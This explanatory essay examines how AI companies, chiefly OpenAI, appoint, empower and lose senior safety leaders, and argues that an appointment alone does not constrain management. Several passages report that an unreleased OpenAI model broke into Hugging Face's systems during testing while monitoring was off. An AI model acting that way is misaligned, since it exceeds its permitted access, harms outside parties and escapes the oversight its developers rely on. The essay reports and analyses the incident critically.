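# Safety leadership at AI companies: competence, mandate, accountability and turnover

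## Safety leaders at AI companies and the problem of disagreement

A safety leader at an AI company is a senior employee whose main duty is to assess or reduce the risks of the company's AI models. Their titles vary (head of safety systems, head of preparedness, responsible scaling officer), as do their powers. Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The risks include what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

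Companies pay well for this work. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the company's December 2025 listing offered $555,000 a year plus equity. The chief executive, Sam Altman, warned applicants that the job would be stressful. A harder problem arises when the person in such a post judges a release unsafe and the chief executive wants to go ahead anyway.

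### From training to release

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. An advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, is an internal panel that reads the test results and makes recommendations to management. A board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, oversees management and can call for reports and review decisions.

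The safety leader's work starts well before a model is ready for release. Under OpenAI's framework, staff first write a threat model, which describes how an AI model could cause severe harm, and the advisory group approves it. Staff then derive thresholds from the threat model. In cybersecurity, a model is at the "High" level if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks. It is at "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Automated tests give a first estimate of a new model's level, and slower studies, some with human experts, check those results. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

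The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation and makes the decision. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI*, the head of preparedness leads the tracking of new capabilities and the design of safeguards, and will "help guide" high-stakes launch decisions. That wording does not give the head authority to make those decisions.

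Decisions made before public release now matter too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, for use inside the company and for release to customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that takes place before staff start using a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers an earlier stage, proposing that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

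In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on its model Astra after finding that it might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. Someone had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be, because test scores alone don't settle those questions. Two competent people can disagree about them after seeing the same results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment".

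### Who holds the posts

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain would fill Heidecke's post in the interim. Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin that the leaders of that work all reported to Jain, whom it called "our head of safety" (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). It is unclear whether Jain's appointment has become permanent.

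In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the title or holder in late 2026 has not been verified, not that the company lacks such a post.

| Company | Post | Holder, late 2026 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | New post, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | Interim in July; "our head of safety" by August; permanence unconfirmed |
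| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Unconfirmed | The team's status is in dispute |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Unconfirmed | Carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy and investigates reports of noncompliance |
| Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | |

### Two questions about accountability

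"Accountability" in a safety leader's post can mean that the leader answers for results, or that the company answers for how it treats the leader's judgement. If a released model helped somebody break into a hospital network, a head of safety who was accountable in the first sense would have to explain why the tests missed the danger, and might lose the job over it. If the head of safety had advised against that release, the company would be accountable in the second sense only if someone could demand an explanation from the chief executive and act on it.

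A company could make its safety leader take the blame for every incident without giving them any means of preventing one. The leader would then be highly accountable for results, but the company would not be accountable at all for ignoring the leader. An announcement that a named executive is now "accountable for safety" establishes, at most, who answers for results.

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes final decisions and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. An executive who overrides the advisory group is therefore formally responsible for that choice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. These checks are internal, however, and they depend on directors learning of the disagreement in time and choosing to act on it.

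### Why an appointment alone does not constrain a company

The central argument has four premises.

1. The appointee is competent.
2. A competent appointee will sometimes judge a company plan unsafe.
3. Management can override, reassign or dismiss the appointee.
4. Outsiders rarely see the disagreement.

Therefore an appointment alone does not constrain the company.

Here, a safety leader constrains a company if the leader prevents management from carrying out a plan that it still wants to pursue after hearing the leader's objections. This definition is deliberately demanding. It excludes cases where the leader persuades management to drop a plan, which is a good outcome but not a constraint.

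The first premise is a concession to the companies. If the appointee is incompetent, the appointment is worth even less.

The second is hard to deny unless one thinks that AI companies never make unsafe plans. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A competent reviewer might well have objected to the plan to test the model without monitoring. Every reviewer may also have made the same mistake, in which case the failure was one of competence and more formal power would not have helped.

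David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in autumn 2026, provides more direct evidence. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint was about culture and does not prove that any particular launch was unsafe, but it does show that someone closely involved in a dozen launches could broadly disagree with how the company runs them.

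For the third premise, at OpenAI, the evidence is in writing. Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, and members serve one-year terms. Management can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's framework spells this out "for the avoidance of doubt": the group has no ability to "filibuster". Reassignment happens too. Rogelberg noted that Aleksander Madry, an earlier head of preparedness, moved in 2024 to a job on AI reasoning in which safety was only a part. (A transfer is not in itself a punishment, and companies move good people around for all sorts of reasons.)

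OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they followed the working norms of the time and that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also acknowledge that different versions of the events are circulating. Because they were staff and not heads of safety, the case shows more about management's power over safety employees than about how management treats a leader who objects.

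The fourth premise is the most open to change. When OpenAI releases a major model, it commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category of risk and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. This commitment does not cover objections from the advisory group. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information, but the public cannot. Outsiders have had trouble establishing even simpler facts. Constantin observed that until August 2026, OpenAI had not named the executive its preparedness work reported to.

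Both leading companies have since given some outsiders access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover discussions with employees, the resolution of disputes and the right to publish. If an evaluator can ask the head of safety whether they advised against a decision, and can publish the answer, premise four is much weaker for that company. But both arrangements are new and voluntary, and access to models and monitoring systems does not automatically include access to an argument between two executives.

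A written framework can constrain a company to some degree even if the appointee cannot, since breaking a published rule is embarrassing and may be unlawful. But the company writes the rule, so management can amend the text a safety leader relies on. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the top threshold. Three of the versions Anthropic (2026) lists for its own policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July of that year. There can be excellent reasons for such revisions, because the technology moves fast and rules become outdated. Anthropic also publishes a separate policy against retaliation towards people who report noncompliance, which bears on premise three.

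### The reply from persuasion

The main reply to this argument is that safety leaders' influence comes mostly from their routine work rather than their formal power. Formal power matters when they and management disagree, but most of the time they agree. A safety leader who chooses the tests, drafts the threat models and attends the planning meetings shapes what management wants, so bad plans are dropped before anyone could use a veto. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave staff a similar reason for the July reorganisation. In the memo, quoted by The Next Web, Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

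Safety leaders can influence decisions without a veto. Executives often lack the expertise to judge a biological-risk evaluation themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can, and overriding a respected expert's written objection is uncomfortable. The pause on Astra, which required no veto, looks like an example. OpenAI stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run, and Altman remarked that it was "a good time to slow down". However, the pause came after a model had broken into another company's systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to the safety staff and how much to the break-in.

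The reply also does not refute the conclusion. Persuasion works on managers who are willing to listen, and managers can grant or withdraw the access it requires. Persuasion is likely to be weakest when a launch is worth the most money.

### One expert, two charters

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, hire the same expert. Alder's charter, much like OpenAI's, makes the expert an adviser. The expert recommends, the chief executive decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Birch's charter, invented for this example, requires the expert's signature on every release and bars the chief executive from dismissing or demoting the expert without the board's consent.

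Both companies have built the same model, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. The safeguards stop most attempts at misuse, but testers got past them twice last week. The expert wants six more weeks to fix the safeguards. A competitor will launch in ten days.

At Alder, the expert writes a memo advising against release. The chief executive reads it carefully, adds some restrictions for new accounts, accepts the remaining risk and launches on day nine. The expert can appeal to the board, which would have to overrule its own chief executive on a technical question within days. The expert can also resign, but would then lose any say over the next model, which will be more dangerous. Staying on and saying nothing in public is a reasonable choice, but outsiders can't distinguish it from agreement.

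At Birch, the same memo stops the launch. To proceed, the chief executive has to produce better evidence, fix the safeguards, or persuade the board to remove the expert. The facts about the model and the quality of the advice are the same, but the charter changes who has to convince whom.

Suppose the expert reviews forty releases over some years and objects to five, and management at either company changes its mind in three of those five cases. The two charters then give different results for two releases out of forty. Someone who saw only the other thirty-eight could not tell Alder from Birch, and would probably conclude that Alder's safety leader was doing very well. The defenders of persuasion are right about those thirty-eight, but the argument about constraint concerns the remaining two, and there is no reason to expect those to be the harmless ones.

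Birch's charter is not clearly better, though. If the expert is wrong about the safeguards, Birch loses six weeks of sales and perhaps its customers. It may never find out that the delay was needless, because a disaster that the expert prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. The expert's competence therefore matters more when the expert has a veto. Even before anyone uses it, the veto gives Birch's chief executive good reason to consult the expert early, and equally good reason to look for a more agreeable candidate next time. Alder's expert, who knows that management can ignore any memo, may start saving objections for the worst cases, so even the count of five may depend partly on the charter.

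Birch's veto also blocks only the uses its wording covers. If it covers only public release, the chief executive can immediately use the model for the company's own code and research while the expert's objection still stands.

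## OpenAI's safety posts from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI is the best-documented case of how an AI company fills, empties and redefines its senior safety posts. Its record is also relevant to the third premise above, that management can reassign or remove the people it appoints.

OpenAI's two most important safety posts are the head of preparedness, who led the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework and catastrophic risks, and the head of safety systems, who leads the work on guardrails and evaluations. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, listed preparedness and safety systems as separate groups in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in spring 2026. He also said about 200 people worked on safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the trial. With a staff of that size, safety work can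 continue while a leadership post is vacant.

In the table, "unconfirmed" has the same meaning as before.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Late 2023 | July 2024 | AI reasoning, at OpenAI |
| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | Late March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team, at OpenAI |
| Head of preparedness | Vacant | Late March 2025 | February 2026 | |
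| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | Between 11 July and 18 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Unconfirmed | November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 | July 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | July 2026, as interim | | |

### The head of preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company introduced its first Preparedness Framework that December, covering four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

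In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to a job on AI reasoning without announcing it. The public learned of the move from The Information, a technology publication, according to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter. A few days after the move, US senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns" at the company. Obsolete offers no evidence that OpenAI moved Madry because of the letter.

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion about influence, which is hard to see from outside. If it is right, a successor who took over Madry's title would still have had to build up the same influence.

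The title went to Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began managing the team's daily work.

Two other senior safety people left OpenAI that year. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), went to Anthropic in August. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. In May OpenAI had put both of them on its new Safety and Security Committee, along with Madry, Altman, some other directors, the head of security and the chief scientist. Within a year, only two of the five employees below Altman, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs.

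Candela gave up the preparedness post in late March 2025, which became public on 14 April in a cheerful LinkedIn post. Candela had gone into management in 2009, had not contributed code for 11 years and wanted to build things again, so had become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. The move looks like a career choice, and nothing in Obsolete's account suggests a quarrel. Still, this was the second time in nine months that OpenAI's lead on catastrophic risk had changed without a public announcement from the company.

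An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" and that the group's leader, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of all decisions about which safeguards were necessary. Agarwal had been at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months. Several teams shared the technical work on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng, was also responsible for the preparedness evaluations.

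People were responsible for the work, but it was hard to find out who they were. On 15 April, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment, OpenAI published the second version of the framework. It described the advisory group's role but did not name its members. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former employee wrote to Obsolete, adding that it was equally unclear whether the company had kept its promises and who was working on them.

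That week, OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the framework updated, but noticed that the company had dropped a promise to test models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering. The spokesperson said Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the new version, so the vacancy should not be blamed for that change, though it left OpenAI without a head of preparedness to defend the change.

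The post stayed empty for about ten months, and OpenAI did not advertise it until December 2025. In February 2026 Altman announced the appointment of Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two of them would make changes across the whole company. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having "not much time" to do the work.

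OpenAI had recently rated a new coding model "High" for cybersecurity risk, so the new head arrived when the framework's thresholds had begun to affect products. That may be why the company wanted one person in the post again after most of a year without one, though coverage of the appointment does not give this reason.

### Three teams that OpenAI dissolved

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI also closed three teams that worked on the long-term dangers or purposes of AI. Each time, it said the people or the research had moved elsewhere in the company.

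The Superalignment team's job was to work out how to safely build AI smarter than humans. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, the same month its two leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left the company. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (2024). Obsolete, citing Fortune, adds that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

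The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Brundage cited limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Other departments absorbed the team. The new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over part of its work, according to Fortune (2024).

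When the closure of these two teams came up at the Musk trial, Kolter replied that other teams were doing some of the research. This is quite likely true, but we can't tell from it how much of the research continued.

Altman announced the third team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this a routine reshuffle and said the employees went to similar work in other groups. It did not specify which groups, according to Particle.news's *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

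Mission Alignment's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, which is a broader and vaguer task than Superalignment's, which was to work out how to control a machine smarter than its makers. Gizmodo's description of Mission Alignment as what "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment therefore overstates the similarity. Closing the seven-person Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety work than closing Superalignment was, and a count of "dissolved safety teams" should probably not give the two equal weight.

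### The July 2026 reorganisation

Two departures became public in the week of 6 July 2026, and the headlines made them easy to confuse. On 9 July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that a top "safety and policy" executive would leave on 24 July. That executive was Achiam, not the head of safety systems, whose exit became public a day later.

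Achiam had been chief futurist since 11 February, according to *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The job was to study how AI might reshape society and to help institutions prepare, a different task from deciding whether a model is safe to release. Achiam had spent nine years at OpenAI, many of them as a safety researcher. He gave no particular reason for leaving, but had been considering it for a long time and felt the moment was right, as 秦 reported in *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had by then joined OpenAI to lead the Strategic Futures team and was due to overlap briefly with Achiam for a handover.

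Heidecke's departure had more effect on how safety work was run. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had been head of safety systems since 2024. On 10 July Wired reported that he was leaving, and that Mark Chen had sent staff a memo about the reorganisation under Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, would replace him and report to Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

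Chen presented the change as a response to speed. According to the memo, OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after shorter cycles, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). The reason is believable, since a safety team that learns of a model late has less time to test it when launches come faster, but it leaves open whether the people who judge a model should report to someone who also runs research. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

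The reports place the reorganisation before Heidecke's departure, but they don't establish whether the merger pushed him out or his decision to leave prompted it. Gizmodo offered a generous reading, that a young industry keeps discovering new places where it needs safety checks and rearranges its staff to match. It also considered a harsher one, that the talk of coordination covers up cuts to safety procedures made to release products sooner, but found no direct evidence for this reading of Heidecke's exit.

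Agarwal left in July as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group's leadership rotates every year, so someone else may already have been chairing it by then. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year in the job.

This happened during a much wider turnover of executives, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. The chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also left within about a month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the changes as a shift in corporate focus, and an anonymous source told Axios that they were a long-overdue clearing out of "underperforming leadership". It is doubtful how far either explanation applies to the safety posts, because Brockman's published remarks were about the sales organisation and the source was describing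 the departures as a group. Still, the wider turnover makes it harder to argue that OpenAI was singling out its safety leaders that summer.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness on 11 July. Five weeks later it had none, and the company and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the preparedness team still existed.

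According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described this as part of "streamlining" before the share sale. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson replied on 18 August. The company says the team has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (AI systems that speed up the development of better AI), who all report to Jain. Engadget then apologised for its earlier story and changed the headline, in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article that day.

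Both accounts describe different senior people as being in charge of different kinds of risk, and Constantin treats that arrangement as undisputed. Engadget adds that Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness and that this is the only change to the team. It does not report what job, if any, he moved to, and the company's statement does not mention him.

Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team remains in dispute, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a team. If a team must have a head who works on nothing else, it ended when Scandinaro's post did, but if the leaders of several subjects need only share a manager, it survives under Jain. OpenAI has used the term loosely. In April 2025 its spokesperson described preparedness work as spread across multiple teams, yet a year later Kolter listed a preparedness team among the company's safety groups. Scandinaro may have rebuilt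 it in the meantime. The company could therefore honestly deny having disbanded the team even if it had made nearly all the changes that the Financial Times described.

A model that is moderately dangerous in both biology and cybersecurity might deserve more concern than a specialist in either field would feel alone, so someone has to look at both results together. Constantin raised this worry in the original article, arguing that no single team now held "the whole picture". By OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to see all of it. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, whereas Scandinaro's whole job was preparedness. OpenAI's statement does not cover whether the specialists below the subject leaders still plan their work together, or whether only Jain brings their findings together.

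The summer's other major event was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack took place between about 10 and 13 July, and the company traced it to its own systems on 20 July and disclosed it a day later. News of the merger of safety and research came out before OpenAI had detected the attack, so the merger cannot have been a reaction to the discovery. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team came about ten days after the disclosure. Judging by the dates alone, it could have been a reaction, but it could equally have been the next step in a reorganisation already under way.

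## Competence: what a safety leader must know and who judges it

OpenAI filled the post of head of preparedness three times between late 2023 and early 2026, and each time it had to decide what made a good candidate. A competent safety leader needs technical judgement of models, knowledge of risk management, and skill at getting decisions carried out across an organisation. People often have one of these without the others.

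Technical judgement means working out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Much of this is knowing when to distrust a test. If testers give a model poor tools, for instance, a low score for hacking may understate its ability.

Knowledge of risk management is about organisations more than machines. It covers how a company decides how much risk to accept, what evidence would make it stop, and how it learns from near misses. An excellent machine-learning researcher may never have had to think about these questions. Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management* that good risk management lets firms take on riskier projects, but that it has to overcome severe biases in individuals and organisations.

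A safety leader also has to get decisions carried out. *How do risk managers become influential?*, a five-year study of two UK banks, examines how risk managers build personal contacts with decision makers and adopt and rework the tools they use. Good technical judgement helps little if a safety leader finds a serious flaw but reports it deep in an appendix, where decision makers are unlikely to see it.

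### What OpenAI advertised for

OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* advertisement, from December 2025, was for a job leading a small team in the Safety Systems department. The duties were to build tests of dangerous capabilities, establish threat models, oversee safeguards, interpret test results, revise the Preparedness Framework and work with other departments to apply it. The new leader was to ensure that results "directly inform launch decisions", but the advertisement did not mention a power to stop a launch.

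Most of the requirements concerned technical judgement. OpenAI wanted deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, experience designing rigorous tests for complex systems, and comfort making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty. It also wanted organisational skills, specifically the ability to "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions" and to deliver good work "on tight timelines".

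Risk management ranked a distant third. The duties included it, since writing threat models and revising the framework are both risk management. But OpenAI did not ask for experience of running a risk department, setting limits or investigating accidents, and it listed threat modelling only as "nice to have". Experience of halting a drug trial or grounding a fleet of aircraft would have been highly relevant, but it did not obviously fit any of the listed qualifications.

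This may have been a sensible choice. Few people can judge a frontier model, and a company can hire others to run the process. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* advertisement describes such a job, which involves streamlining safety reviews and bringing together the views of research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. An advertisement is also only the first stage of hiring, and interviewers may have tested for things it left out.

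OpenAI's head of preparedness would receive "generous equity" and could earn performance bonuses. The job was "at-will", meaning OpenAI could dismiss the holder at any time without giving a reason, and the company reserved the right to change the pay based on its own results.

### Whether expertise can replace formal power

Some defenders of the present arrangements would say that a good enough safety leader doesn't need a veto. Executives already rely on experts to interpret the evidence, and a respected researcher they ignore may leave for a competitor and take colleagues along.

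Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) add in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* that senior executives do complicated work that is hard to monitor, so those who don't believe in a plan can easily delay it, adjust their orders slightly or misreport what is feasible. A talented chief executive foresees this and avoids plans that senior staff won't support, so the staff can influence decisions without a veto or open disagreement.

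They looked for this effect in large US companies, counting executives as independent if they had joined the firm before the current chief executive took office. Companies with fewer independent executives were less profitable and did worse after large acquisitions. In the version published in 2013, their shareholders had lost about 45% four years after such a deal, compared with 16% at companies with more independent executives, according to strategy+business' *The Power of “Independent” Senior Executives*.

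The measure is crude. In the 2005 version, 4,307 of the 11,179 yearly observations of companies are based on the seniority of a single executive. The outcome is also financial and doesn't measure safety. Still, the study is evidence that subordinates can restrain their boss. It complicates the claim about expertise, though, because the executives who seemed to restrain the boss were the ones the boss hadn't hired.

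An expert can also be right about the facts and still be overruled. Suppose the safety leader convinces everybody that a model has a 2% chance of enabling a serious attack. The heads of product and sales, who are also competent, explain what a delay would cost. The chief executive believes all three and launches. Technical expertise helped establish the 2% estimate, but it can't settle whether that risk is acceptable, and the chief executive makes that decision.

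OpenAI has sometimes accepted the loss of respected people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, among recent departures, and links several of them to disagreements over resources and research priorities. These disputes were mostly not about safety, but a company that accepts losing a vice-president over research priorities would probably also let a head of preparedness leave over a launch.

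### How the employer's choice filters the candidates

A safety leader will judge another person's plans, and that person usually has a large say in choosing the leader. This affects who gets the job, in four steps.

1. The chief executive defines the job. If it carries no veto, some of the people who would most want one don't apply.
2. The chief executive looks for sound judgement among the applicants. Judgement that resembles one's own tends to look sound.
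3. The chief executive makes an offer. A candidate who expects to lose every serious argument may turn it down.
4. The new leader starts work. One who objects often is more likely to resign, or to find that management has moved them elsewhere, so the leaders who last tend to be the ones who agree.

None of this requires bad faith. When Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro's appointment, he wrote that he would sleep better that night, as VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* reported. He was presumably sincere and may well have had good grounds for his confidence. But we should expect a chief executive to be confident in an appointee whether the filter is working strongly or not at all.

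Scandinaro's background is some evidence against a strong filter for compliant candidates. He came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly because they thought OpenAI's safety measures were insufficient, as The Decoder points out. An executive who wanted a safety leader to approve everything could have found a more compliant candidate. Companies sometimes have good reasons to want a demanding safety leader, such as reassuring regulators or their own staff, and some executives know they need somebody to disagree with them.

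An invented example shows how much the filter can matter. Suppose twenty qualified candidates are equally good at telling safe models from unsafe ones and differ only in how readily they object. Ten are cautious and object whenever they have a serious doubt, while ten are permissive and object only when they are nearly sure a model is unsafe. Four of the cautious candidates don't want the job without a veto, and the chief executive rules out another three as hard to work with. That leaves three cautious candidates and ten permissive ones. If the chief executive picks one of the thirteen at random, the chance of getting a cautious leader is 23%, down from 50%.

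Now suppose the company plans 100 launches, of which 20 are unsafe. The two kinds of leader would respond like this:

| Leader | Objections to the 20 unsafe launches | Objections to the 80 safe launches | Launches approved | Share of approved launches that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 | 16 | 66 | 3% |
| Permissive | 9 | 1 | 90 | 12% |

An outsider hears that the safety leader has approved a launch, but doesn't know which kind of leader the company has. Before hearing this, the outsider should put the chance that the launch is unsafe at 20%. If the company had chosen its leader at random from all twenty candidates, the approval would lower that chance to about 8%. With the filter, the approval lowers it only to (3 × 2 + 10 × 11) / (3 × 66 + 10 × 90), or about 11%. If the outsider knew that the leader was cautious, the chance would be 3%.

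So agreement between the leader and the company is only weak evidence of safety, and it gets weaker as the filter gets stronger. Objections become more reliable as the filter gets stronger. The cautious leader objects 34 times and is right 18 times (53%), while the permissive leader objects 10 times and is right 9 times (90%). A chief executive who has chosen an agreeable safety leader therefore has an especially good reason to listen when that leader objects.

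### Experts on bank boards

Nobody has measured whether AI companies are safer when their safety leaders have more expertise, and there are too few such companies for a good statistical study. Banks are the closest comparison with a large sample. After the 2008 crisis, many reformers blamed bank directors for not understanding finance. If they were right, banks with more financial experts on their boards should have been more careful.

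Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. An early version of the study, the 2010 draft *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. An expert was someone who worked in a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or economics, or invested professionally. On average, only about a quarter of independent directors qualified.

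In that draft, a bank whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher had a further 5% drop in its stock returns over 2007 and 2008, when the average drop was 40%. Controlling for real-estate lending and similar exposures removed this link in the full sample, but not among large banks. Before the crisis, banks with more experts had more volatile daily stock prices, and large banks with more experts had smaller capital buffers. Banks with more experts also did better on the stock market in 2006, so the extra risk seemed profitable for a while.

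In a 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Experts may be more comfortable with complicated financial products, or they may have understood that their duty to shareholders was to favour more risk. Governments insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks, so shareholders keep the gains from a risky bet while others bear part of the loss.

These are correlations, and banks that wanted to take more risk may have sought out expert directors. The 2014 article rules out one version of this explanation, in which powerful chief executives picked experts who would approve their plans. This counts somewhat against the selection argument, at least for bank boards. It also makes the result more troubling, because expertise went with more risk even where the chief executive hadn't picked the experts for that purpose.

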